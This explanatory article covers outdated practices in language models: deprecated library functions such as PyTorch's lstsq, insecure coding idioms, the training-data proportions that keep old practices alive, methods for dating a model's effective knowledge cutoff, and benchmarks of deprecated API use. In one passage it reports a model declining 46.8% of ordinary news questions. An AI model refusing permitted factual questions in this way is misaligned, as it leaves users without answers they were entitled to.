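# Outdated practices in trained language models: how to find them and correct them

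## What a stale norm is and how a model comes to hold one

A large language model learns to produce text, including computer code, from a very large collection of earlier writing. Much of that writing teaches people things like which function to call, which drug to give first, and how to word a warning. When practices change, the old instructions stay online, and a model that learned from them can keep recommending a practice years after the people responsible for it dropped it. Most research on this problem concerns software, because software projects publish the date they replace a function, and a program can count how often a model still uses the old one. Medicine, law and safety policy have the same problem, but there is less data to measure it with.

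A *norm* is a rule or accepted way of doing something. A *stale norm* is one that a model still follows after the relevant authority or community has replaced it. Age alone does not make a norm stale. Programmers still sort lists with quicksort, which Tony Hoare published in 1961, and no authority has withdrawn it.

A stale norm also differs from a stale fact because it shapes what a model does without appearing as a statement. A reader can check a model's statement about who is prime minister and find that it names the previous one. But when a model writes a program that calls a replaced function, the program contains no statement that the function is current for the reader to check. Quizzing the model does not show whether it follows a norm, because it can give the right rule when asked and break it in the next program it writes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation,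 calls this the knowledge–actuation gap, the difference between a model's score on questions about secure coding and the rate at which it produces code that is both secure and working. Some of that gap is ordinary programming failure, since code that does not run also lowers that rate.

### Three names for one calculation

The developers of PyTorch, a widely used library of ready-made functions for building machine-learning systems, changed their recommended function for solving least-squares problems twice in under two years. Such a function takes tables of numbers A and B and finds the table X that brings AX as close as possible to B. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* that the developers deprecated `torch.gels` in August 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in June 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

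A *deprecated interface* is a library function that still works but that its maintainers advise against using and plan to remove. PyTorch has since removed both old names. The code change *Remove deprecated torch.gels (#26480)* removed the older one, and version 1.13 dropped `torch.lstsq` in October 2022. A program that calls either one on a current release stops with an error.

An outdated call that raises an error does less harm than one that runs and returns a wrong answer. In 2021, PyTorch's `torch.lstsq` gave way to `torch.linalg.lstsq`, which takes its arguments in the reverse order and returns different values alongside the solution, according to the developers' warning on the old function's documentation page. Wang, Huang and colleagues mistakenly describe the change as a move to a new package that left the parameters alone. Anyone who changes only the name turns `torch.lstsq(B, A)`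 into `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)`. The two tables have the same number of rows, so the call can run without an error and solve the wrong problem, finding the X that brings BX close to A.

An *insecure idiom* is a common way of writing code that leaves a known security weakness. For example, programmers often build a database query by pasting a user's input straight into the query text, which lets an attacker type commands where the programmer expected a name. Insecure idioms can outlive deprecated interfaces because new releases usually don't remove them. The code still runs, and tutorials still teach it.

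### Why the amount of old text matters

Developers train a language model by having it assign a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage. They then adjust the model's *weights*, its internal numbers, so that the token that came next in the passage gets a higher probability. They repeat this across an enormous body of text collected up to a date called the *training cutoff*. The knowledge stored in the weights after training is the model's *parametric knowledge*, as distinct from information in the prompt.

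No step in this procedure checks whether a practice is current. Suppose many pages lead up to the same point, and a fraction *f* of them continue with the old function while the rest continue with the new one. If the model has no other way to tell the pages apart and gives the old function probability *p*, its average penalty is −*f* log *p* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *p* equals *f*, so the model does best by reproducing the proportions in the text. The way people run models can then exaggerate the majority. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, a function used in 60% of the pages will appear in 100% of the answers.

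Most of a model's training text can still teach an old practice a year after it was replaced. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 pages a year teach the old way of doing a task for nine years. The authority then replaces it, and 1,000 pages teach the new way in the one year left before the training cutoff. The model is trained on 9,000 old pages and 1,000 new ones, so 90% of the text is out of date even though everyone who wrote in the final year got it right.

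At that rate, the new pages match the old ones in number nine years after the change, or eight years after this cutoff. This assumes that no page written after the change repeats the old way. If 20% of them do, each year adds 200 pages with the old way and 800 with the new, and it takes 15 years for the numbers to match. At 40% it takes 45 years, and at 50% it never happens. (The formula is 9 / (1 − 2*c*), where *c* is the share of later pages that repeat the old way.) But if interest in the task surges and 3,000 correct pages appear each year, it takes only three years.

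The 90% figure may be too pessimistic for software. Wang, Huang and colleagues searched public code for 145 pairs of old and new functions in eight Python libraries. They found 9,022 pieces of code that used the old version and 19,103 that used the new one, so 32% were old. The share was 42% for PyTorch and 61% for Transformers, though the Transformers figure rests on only 163 pieces of code. The researchers used these counts as a proxy for training sets they could not inspect. Copying does look common, however. *APILOT* (Bai, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that about 80% of developers do not regularly update the packages their code depends on, so old calls stay in public code long after the replacement arrives.

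The best controlled evidence gives little reason to expect training to favour the better practice regardless of how often each appears. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the 86-million-parameter model put 59% of the probability on the correct one, measured against every error the generator could have made. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones got between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the answers, so in effect the models had no preference. A superseded practice is much more like the consistent rule than a random error, because it is internally consistent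 and used to be right. These were tiny models trained on school mathematics, and another consistent false rule in the same study fared somewhat worse against the correct solutions, so the result is suggestive at most for large commercial systems.

How often a fact appears in the training data only partly determines whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models generally recall frequent facts better, but also forget some very frequent ones as training proceeds. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2, a 2023 model, on invented biographies that contradicted one another. The model favoured newspaper-style text over novel-style text in about 64% of comparisons, and it also favoured sources that agreed with the majority of the other texts. These two preferences have opposite effects on the learning of a new norm, because official documentation is formal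 but at first disagrees with nearly everything else in the training data.

A model can also keep both versions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained four models on pairs of conflicting statements. Each model then gave the two versions almost equal probability (0.37 and 0.37 for Qwen3, the newest of the four). Across five rewordings of the same question, three of the models gave each version as the top answer at least once in more than 65% of cases. Two people who ask the same thing in different words can therefore get different norms from the same model.

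### Three causes, and the remedy each suggests

The simplest cause is that the practice changed after the training cutoff. The new practice is not in the model's training data, so rewording the question cannot bring it out. Recent models have a shorter gap between cutoff and release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a training data cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1. But the company has also committed not to retire the model before September 2027, when its newest training text will be at least fourteen months old. The natural remedies are to put current documentation in the prompt or to train the model further on newer text. Removing the old habit alone may be harder in these cases. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to remove deprecated interfaces from three small code models and had considerably more trouble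 with those deprecated after a model's cutoff than before it. That fits the arithmetic above, since hardly anyone had a reason to write the code differently before the deprecation.

A model's training data can also contain both the old and the new version, with the old one more common. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to mark each library with a version number. The typical version chosen was released 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff. Both ends of that range depend on cutoffs the researchers got by asking the models, which is unreliable, but the lag was still about 16 months for GPT-5.4, whose cutoff did not depend on this method. Ignorance of newer events explains little of this, because 72% to 91% of the catalogued security flaws in the chosen versions, depending on the model,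 were public before the cutoff. The researchers' explanation is that older releases have had years to accumulate in documentation and project files, and for the same reason a model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge matches best, often falls before the official one.

Developers can fix the cause here by adding dates to the training text, filtering it or rebalancing it, or by changing the weights so that the model no longer favors the old version. Outside information also helps. In the same study, supplying version constraints from an external source substantially reduced exposure to known flaws, while telling models in plain language to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference.

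The remaining cause is the prompt. A model that has learned the new practice may still use the old one when the prompt contains older code. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that models from 2024 and earlier chose the deprecated function far more often when the surrounding code was old. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found a similar problem in newer systems. It tested five coding agents (models that edit a project's files by themselves) on real C and C++ projects, and all five copied security flaws from existing code. Yet when the agents later reviewed their own work, they identified the flaws in 69.9% of reviews on average. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models were given back 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable, and they recognised the problem in 70 (79%). The test included no safe code, so a model that flagged everything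 would have scored 100%, and the result doesn't show how well models can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

If a model has already learned the new practice, training it on more text about that practice would help little. It is better to clean up the code or documents that go into the prompt, name the required practice explicitly, and check the output automatically. Warnings alone help only partly. In the coding-agent study, the security gap between tasks set in flawed code and tasks set in sound code was 25% to 49% with no extra instructions, and 11% to 32% when the researchers warned the agents against copying bugs or reminded them about security.

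Two simple checks help tell the causes apart. The first is whether the practice changed before the model's cutoff. If it did, the second is to give the model the task several times, in different wordings, with no old material in the prompt. A model that still uses the old practice most of the time probably does so because of the balance of its training data, while one that switches to the new practice was responding to the context. The causes can overlap. PyTorch replaced `torch.lstsq` in June 2021, so a model with a 2023 cutoff could call it because of its training data, the file it is editing, or both.

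### A register of changed norms

All of this requires a list of what has changed, so the first step for anyone who deploys a model is to write one. For each norm, the list gives the old practice, its replacement, the date of the change, the authority behind it, and the harm if the model misses it.

| Old practice | Replacement | Date | Authority | Harm if missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `torch.gels(B, A)` | `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)` | August 2019 | PyTorch developers | Program stops with an error |
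| `torch.lstsq(B, A)` | `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)` | June 2021; removed October 2022 | PyTorch developers | Program stops, or solves the wrong problem if only the name changes |
| Pasting user input into a database query | Query with separate parameters | No single date | Secure-coding standards | Attacker reads or alters the data |

No team can test everything, so the harm column sets the order of work. For software, much of the raw material already exists. PyTorch's release notes for version 1.2, *New TorchScript API with Improved Python Language Coverage, Expanded ONNX Export, NN.Transformer*, include a table of ten removed linear-algebra functions, with columns headed "Removed" and "Use Instead". Wang, Huang and colleagues compiled their pairs by hand. Two of them independently read the documentation and change logs of eight libraries, and a third resolved the differences. The work took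 about three working days and produced 247 candidate pairs. Bai and colleagues found documentation too uneven for automatic collection, so they had a program compare successive versions of the code. Their register covered 15 Python packages and held 221 deprecated functions, 100 with security patches and 402 whose usage had changed.

A register can also go stale. One written in 2019 would have listed `torch.lstsq` as the replacement for `torch.gels`, but `torch.lstsq` was itself deprecated in June 2021. Each row should give the current replacement, and somebody has to recheck it whenever the authority publishes a new version.

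Authorities sometimes disagree about the right practice, often because their advice applies to different places or versions. Drug regulators in two countries can each be right for their own patients. PyTorch 1.7 has no `torch.linalg.lstsq`, so a project that cannot upgrade from it should keep using `torch.lstsq`. Such cases need separate rows, each marked with the place or version it covers. If the dispute is over what an authority decided, its own current text is more authoritative than anyone's summary, as the reversed arguments in PyTorch show.

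Sometimes bodies with authority over the same people really do recommend different things, as when two medical societies set different ages for starting a screening test. The register should then include both positions with their dates and mark the row as disputed. A model that follows either society is not following a stale norm, so a tester should instead check whether it tells the user about the disagreement. If a product needs a default, whoever is accountable for the harm should choose it, record the reason, and reconsider the choice when either society revises its advice.

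## Finding out what date a model's knowledge comes from

Developers can use the training cutoff that vendors publish to check whether a model's training data could cover a change. A model with a cutoff of June 2026, for example, cannot have been trained on text about a change made in July. But the cutoff is only the date of the newest text in the data. It doesn't show how much of the data is older, or which version of a practice the model will follow.

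At least one vendor, Anthropic, has partly acknowledged the problem. Its *Models overview* has listed two dates per model, a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which can be earlier. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from text through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025. Anthropic's newer model page shows one date, June 2026, for all four current models and refers readers to a separate site for the two cutoffs. Even the reliable knowledge cutoff is a single date for everything the model learned, so readers couldn't tell from either cutoff if a model was current on election results but years behind on tax rules.

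### Matching a model to old versions of Wikipedia

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) proposes dating a model's knowledge separately for each source of text. It defines a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely. One model can therefore have many effective cutoffs, perhaps one for Wikipedia and another for a software library's documentation.

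Their measure of a match is *perplexity*, which is a score for how badly a model predicts a passage. The model reads the passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ), or one divided by their geometric mean. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. Models usually score low on text they have seen many times. The method works as follows:

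1. Take the 5,000 Wikipedia pages with the most edits, leaving out topics that had no page in 2016.
2. Download each page as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023, which gives 85 versions.
3. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
4. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and average the rest.
5. Rescale the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, and read the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

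The rescaling lets different models share one chart, but it hides how deep the dip is, since even a nearly flat curve will stretch from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues advise treating the result as a spread of dates because the minimum is not always sharp. Still, the location of the minimum was fairly stable. Small models had noisier curves than large ones from the same family but reached their lowest point in the same month, and the results became unreliable only when the researchers cut the set to 50 pages.

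Models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020. The Pile's copy of Wikipedia dates from that month, and the dataset's builders deliberately included it three times. RedPajama, an open model from 2023, best matched versions from mid-2019, even though its training data contains a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data of several models, a total of nearly four trillion tokens. For each Wikipedia page, they retrieved the ten most similar documents, kept those within a small edit distance of some version of the page, and assigned each one to the month whose version it most resembled. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

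Most of these old copies came from Common Crawl, an archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web and supplies much of the training text for many models. A snapshot from 2023 contains whatever was online in 2023, including versions of Wikipedia articles that date back to 2016. A developer who adds a newer snapshot to make a model more current therefore also adds a lot of old text.

*Deduplication*, in which developers delete repeated documents, missed many copies that it should have removed. In the training data of a model called FalconRW, the researchers found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. FalconRW's builders had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites remained, and the model best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020. In another data set, two copies of the article on Natalie Portman differed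 only in spacing. RedPajama's data held ten identical copies of the article on Adam Sandler.

More thorough deduplication would not necessarily fix this. The Pythia model trained on the ordinary Pile has a sharp minimum at March 2020. The version trained on a deduplicated Pile has no sharp minimum and matches an earlier date, because deduplication removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia and left the older versions from Common Crawl with more influence.

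The researchers also ran the test on New York Times articles, sorted by month of publication. The perplexity of models with data up to 2020 rose in early 2020, as their official cutoffs would predict. Newspapers rarely rewrite an article after publication, so few older versions exist alongside the final one. Official guidance is more like Wikipedia, because it is revised and the earlier versions stay online. The problem may be worse for software documentation. Many projects keep the pages for every past release online, and the pages for neighbouring releases are often nearly identical, the kind of copy that deduplication misses. Cheng and colleagues did not test guidance or documentation, but the mechanism is not specific to encyclopedias.

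None of the models with known training data is newer than early 2024. The results are more speculative for models with undisclosed data. Llama 2 and Mistral both matched versions of Wikipedia much older than their official cutoffs would suggest. Other evidence also suggests that Llama 2 answers questions mostly as of 2019. Google's Gemma matched a later version of Wikipedia, from roughly 2021.

### The year implied by verb tense

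Another way to date a model is to check which verb tense it predicts after a given year, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues did in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They gave models the words "In 1960 there", repeated this for a long run of other years, and looked at the probabilities for the next word. "Was" and "were" are likely after a past year, and "is", "are" and "will" are likely after a future one. They took the model's current year to be the first one in which the present and future forms together were more likely than the past forms.

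The tests covered 13 *base models*, which are trained to predict the next word but have had no further training on instructions or conversations. The tense-based estimate of the year differed from the official training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. A version of the tense-based method that also estimated the month was off by 0.75 years, and more than half of that error came from one model, for which the estimated present was January 2029.

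The year a model gives when asked is a separate quantity. Before any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), the small open model OLMo2-1B gave different years in response to ten differently worded prompts, with an average of 2011 and a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, it said 2023 every time. When the fine-tuning was repeated without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently said 2021. So fine-tuning seems to teach a model to settle on a single year, and the dates in the fine-tuning examples affect which year.

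The two years also seem to come from different places inside the model. In the larger OLMo2-7B, the researchers could change the verb tense by replacing one small component of the model's internal activity at the year's last token with the same component from a prompt about a different year. They found no comparable location for the stated year. The parts of the network that mattered changed whenever they reworded the question.

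For OLMo2-7B, the various methods give the following dates:

| Measure | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Official training cutoff | December 2023 |
| Verb tense | 2024 |
| Closest version of Wikipedia | September 2018 |
| Stated year before fine-tuning | 2016 on average |
| Stated year after fine-tuning | 2023 |

### Why the two methods disagree

Comparing 0.85 years with 2.71 makes the perplexity method look much worse than it is, because both figures measure distance from the official training cutoff, which that method was never meant to recover. Five of the 13 models were trained on the Pile, and the perplexity method gave March 2020 for all five. That is the correct date of the Wikipedia copy in the data, but it counts as a six-month error against the official cutoff of September 2020. The tense method was off by about five months on those five models, so the two methods performed about equally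 well on them.

Nearly all the difference comes from the other eight models, where the perplexity method was off by about 49 months on average and the tense method by about 13. For RedPajama, one of the eight, the perplexity method gave a date of June 2019, four years before the official cutoff. The search of its training data showed that old versions of Wikipedia did predominate, so at least in that case, the estimate counted as an error accurately describes what the model learned.

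The two methods probably disagree because old text affects them differently. A page written in 2015 rarely contains the words "In 2022 there", so it has almost no influence on which verb the model expects after them. Only text written shortly before, during or after 2022 has much influence. The tense method therefore roughly measures the date of the latest text a model has seen in quantity. But if the training text contains enough copies of a Wikipedia article from 2015, the model will predict that version better than the 2023 one, and the perplexity method will pick the older version. OLMo2's training fits this explanation. The tense method dated the 7B model to 2022 after the first of its two training stages and to 2024 after the second, which used a smaller, curated set of text.

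For stale norms, the dominant version matters more. An experiment in an appendix by van Adrichem and colleagues comes close to showing this directly. They asked the OLMo2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics or the most recently appointed British prime minister. The base models gave the answer that was correct at their 2023 cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and a real but outdated answer for 81%. Yet the same models' use of verb tense puts the present in 2023 or 2024. A developer who relied on that estimate would expect current answers to questions like these, and would usually be wrong.

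The date of the latest text still helps check whether a model could have seen the replacement. But neither method gives a date for a particular norm. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia may differ from its cutoff for PyTorch's documentation or a hospital's prescribing rules, and finding those cutoffs would require collecting dated versions of the documents and running the perplexity test on them. This should be practical for a model with public weights, given that the Wikipedia results held up with 100 pages.

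### What telling a model the date can do

Software that runs a language model often puts today's date in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. This may not bring the rest of the model's behaviour up to date. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested three ways of changing the year a model treats as current, mostly in versions of OLMo2-1B, and none reliably changed both the year the model states and the year implied by its verb tenses.

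In the first test, the system prompt stated a target year, which was varied across all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A model fine-tuned with this kind of system prompt stated the target year in 94.6% of cases. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in 1.7% of cases, about six of the 351, and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Without this fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The problem persisted in larger and newer models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B stated the target year every time, but its tenses matched only 1.1% of targets. Qwen3.5-27B had the best tense result, at 53.3%.

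The researchers also fine-tuned eight models on data in which they had shifted the years by a fixed amount. The stated year was within one year of the target in all eight. The tense-based year matched the target only for 2029. It was 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058. For the furthest targets, including 1988 and 2223, it stayed between 2020 and 2022. *Model editing*, which makes a small, targeted change to the weights, could change either year but not both. Edits aimed at the stated year matched all eight targets but left the tense-based year between 2020 and 2023. Edits aimed at tense brought the tense-based year within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

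Most of these targets are much further away than users need, since a deployed model has to be moved forward by only a year or two. For the nearest future target, 2029, the shifted fine-tuning gave a stated year of 2030 and a tense-based year of 2029, which would be accurate enough for most purposes. The prompt alone gave 2029 on both measures, but the tense-based match could be a coincidence because that measure varied so little overall. The results are stronger evidence that a prompt cannot move a model by decades than that it cannot move one by a year.

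The tense a model uses also doesn't reliably show whether it follows current practices. A model may wrongly write "In 2025 there will be" and still choose the current function, or it may use the right tense and choose an outdated function. The experiments do establish that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is no evidence that the rest of the model's output is up to date.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) provides a more direct test. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts, which changed every postal address in the country. At least 20 of the 67 models tested had learned about the reform. But when asked plain questions about old addresses, with no date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding just a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%, depending on the model.

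Where the date appeared made a large difference. In a follow-up test on 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt and switched off reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When they put an "as of" date in the question and left reasoning on, seven of eight models gave no such answers. They ran each test once and designed this part after seeing earlier results, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The questions also used old place names, which may have made the models more likely to give old provinces, just as old code in a prompt makes models more likely to use old functions.

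Other evidence suggests that recent models are quite sensitive to dates in a prompt. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models real monthly economic data with a false date, 66 months from the true one, and asked for market forecasts. The forecasts tended to follow the false date, becoming pessimistic when it fell in a known crisis. This happened in all six of the 2026 models tested and in none of the three 2024 models that could be measured. A date in a prompt can therefore draw out what a model has learned about that period, but not a practice newer than its training data.

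### Measurements on commercial models

Outsiders generally cannot run the perplexity method on commercial models, because it needs probabilities that vendors do not provide. Researchers instead ask about dated events and look for the month in which the answers fail. Jia gave each model a month, asked 20 times for the market outcome that followed, and took the last month in which the model offered a recollection in more than 10% of its answers. For most models with an official date, the measured one was earlier:

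| Model | Vendor's date | Measured date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 (reliable cutoff) | October 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable cutoff) | October 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 (two models) | January 2025 | May to June 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 |

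The smaller gaps in this table may not mean much. When Jia changed the randomness setting used to sample answers, one model's measured date moved by four months, as much as the gaps for the two Claude models. The gaps of six to eight months for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 are harder to dismiss. A different test supports the Gemini result. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and used a statistical procedure to find when the quality of the answers dropped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found drops in March and June 2024.

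The same test shows that a model's own statement of its cutoff is unreliable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, while the company's stated date was July 2024 and the measured date was September 2023.

Pęzik and colleagues also found more than one drop in many models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. They suggest that such a model may have had its main training on text up to early 2023 and a lighter update later. That is possible, but at least 13 of the models in their results, from nine companies, have a drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies all finished their main training together. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in how much news text was available to train on, would better explain the shared date. Claude Sonnet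 4 also declined to answer 46.8% of the questions in the middle period, and a refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

The most current test is *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts first made public that month. *FinCutBench* fits a model's results with a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and ends at a low level. It reports the months when the decline starts and ends, which show how gradually the model's knowledge runs out, as a single cutoff date can't. In a check of whether these dates predict anything else, two models, Sol and Luna, became significantly worse at recalling company earnings and ranking American assets past the measured boundary, although the effects varied between markets and tasks.

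All three tests ask about new events, so they are closer to the tense method than to the perplexity method. They estimate how far a model's knowledge extends but reveal little about which version of a revised practice it tends to use. The gap between the two can be large. Jia found that GPT-5.4-mini's knowledge of events reached a month past its official cutoff, but in the library-version test described earlier, the larger GPT-5.4 typically chose releases about 16 months older than its cutoff. The models and tasks differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Still, a team that looked only at the first figure would expect up-to-date code, and it can check this by counting which versions the model writes.

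## Measuring outdated interfaces in generated code

To count how often a model writes outdated calls, a tester needs pairs of old and new functions, plus unfinished code in which either would fit. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* describes such a test, which Wang and colleagues built starting from 247 pairs they had collected by hand. Much of the later work on the problem cites this test.

A plain text search of public code would miss many calls to these functions because programmers abbreviate. After the line `import pandas as pd`, `pd.DataFrame` means `pandas.DataFrame`, and a later call such as `dt.loc()` doesn't include the library's name. The researchers therefore used a program to parse 113,660 files, expand the short names, and keep the functions that contained a matching call. They dropped every pair for which they couldn't find both old and new examples, which left 145 pairs from eight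 libraries.

Next they cut each function off just above the line with the call, which left 28,125 prompts for models to complete. Of these, 9,022 came from functions that used the old interface (*old contexts*) and 19,103 from functions that used the new one (*current contexts*). Seven models each completed every prompt once, always choosing the most probable next token.

The program then sorted the completions by whether they called the old function, the new function or something else. *Plausibility* is the share that call either version of the function:

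plausibility = (old + new) / (old + new + other)

The *deprecated usage rate* ignores the other calls:

deprecated usage rate = old / (old + new)

Neither number means much alone. A model that hardly ever calls either function will make few deprecated calls without being up to date.

| Model | Plausibility | Deprecated, old contexts | Deprecated, current contexts | Deprecated, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
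| CodeGen-350M | 11.0% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen-2B | 18.8% | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| CodeGen-6B | 22.7% | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 11.0% | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 9.3% | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.4% | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2% | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

Overall, 25% to 38% of the plausible completions used the deprecated function. The surrounding code made far more difference than the choice of model, with rates of 70% to 90% in outdated code and 9% to 18% in current code. All seven models date from early 2024 or before, so these percentages don't describe current models.

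GPT-3.5's deprecated rate of 37.4% covers only the completions that called either the deprecated function or its replacement. Those were 13.2% of its completions, so about 4.9% of all its completions called the deprecated one. Later papers sometimes quote these rates as if they covered everything a model writes. Liu and colleagues describe the 37.4% as the share of GPT-3.5's API calls that were deprecated, and *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), a study of model editing, describes it as the deprecated share of the model's API predictions.

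### How the mix of old and current code changes the result

The overall rate also depends on how many old contexts the tester happens to include. Here are the approximate counts behind CodeLlama-7B's 34.2%:

| | Old contexts | Current contexts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 9,022 | 19,103 | 28,125 |
| Plausible completions | 1,949 (21.6%) | 4,642 (24.3%) | 6,591 (23.4%) |
| Deprecated calls | 1,693 (86.9%) | 562 (12.1%) | 2,255 (34.2%) |

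Old contexts supplied 32% of the prompts but 75% of the deprecated calls. With equal numbers of old and current contexts, the same model would have a deprecated usage rate of

(0.216 × 0.869 + 0.243 × 0.121) / (0.216 + 0.243) = 47%

The same model would have a rate of 79% in a codebase where 90% of the contexts were old, and 19% in one where 10% were old.

The mix of old and current contexts also distorts comparisons between models. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models generally use more deprecated functions, and the rate rises from 24.9% for the smallest CodeGen model to 34.2% for the largest. But old contexts supplied 29% of the largest model's plausible completions and 23% of the smallest one's. If the smallest model had the same mix as the largest, its rate would have been 29%, so nearly half of the increase comes from the mix. A team that wants a figure for its own work should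 measure old and current contexts separately, then weight the two rates by how common each context is in its own code.

Many teams will have plenty of old contexts, because human developers replace deprecated calls slowly. Wang and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which programmers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated uses, and one by Hora and colleagues in which most systems were not changed in response to a deprecation. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how applications move from one language model to another, cites similar results for Smalltalk and for Java, where developers largely ignored deprecation warnings. In *LibEvoBench* (2026), Cipollone, Titov and colleagues examined about 70,000 files in which Python projects list the libraries they need, and found many projects set to use releases several years old. The old call is correct for some of those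 projects, because the replacement doesn't exist in the release they use.

The same code later becomes training data. Rewriting 22% of the old pages in the earlier invented example would lower the outdated share only from 90% to 70%, even if no copies of the originals survived. Current calls outnumber outdated ones in the code that Wang and colleagues searched, probably more because of new projects than because of repairs.

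### Why simple renamings are hardest

Wang and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind the completions. For each prompt, they fed the old name into the model token by token and added up the log probabilities, then did the same with the new name:

score(name) = Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens of the name)

They compared the two scores with a paired t-test, which uses the difference between the scores within each prompt. All six models with public weights gave the old name a significantly higher score in old contexts and the new name a significantly higher score in current ones. Longer names tend to get lower sums, which puts a replacement like `torch.linalg.lstsq` at a disadvantage, but length can't explain a preference that reverses with the context. The test also includes prompts where the model called something else, so low plausibility affects it less.

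Sometimes the context almost reveals which function to use. One of the current prompts contains a line requiring PyTorch 1.9 or later, the release in which `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq`. Usually the clues are weaker, such as the names of variables and other functions. For each pair, the researchers collected the names that appeared in old and in current contexts, and divided the number found in both by the number found in either. The average was 0.266, so the two kinds of code look quite different. Memorization may also play a part, because the prompts came from public code and the models' training data could have included the same functions.

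When old and current code look alike, the model has less to go on. This is the researchers' explanation for the large differences between libraries:

| Library | Pairs | Old share of prompts | Similarity of contexts | Deprecated usage rate across models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NumPy | 3 | 16% | 0.056 | under 20% |
| scikit-learn | 18 | 45% | 0.060 | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 57 | 24% | 0.078 | under 25% |
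| SciPy | 4 | 14% | 0.094 | 30–50% |
| seaborn | 3 | 40% | 0.054 | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 21 | 42% | 0.126 | 50–70% |
| Pandas | 10 | 50% | 0.193 | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 29 | 61% | 0.672 | 40–100% |

In version 1.9, PyTorch moved many of its linear-algebra functions from `torch` to `torch.linalg`. The code before `torch.lstsq` looks much like the code before `torch.linalg.lstsq`, so it barely helps a model choose between the two names. The order of the arguments also changed, but this doesn't help the model choose because the arguments come after the name. A deeper redesign tends to change the neighbouring lines too, and those lines then show which version the programmer is using. Simple renamings are the easiest changes to repair automatically, though, and the same paper later describes an attempt to do so.

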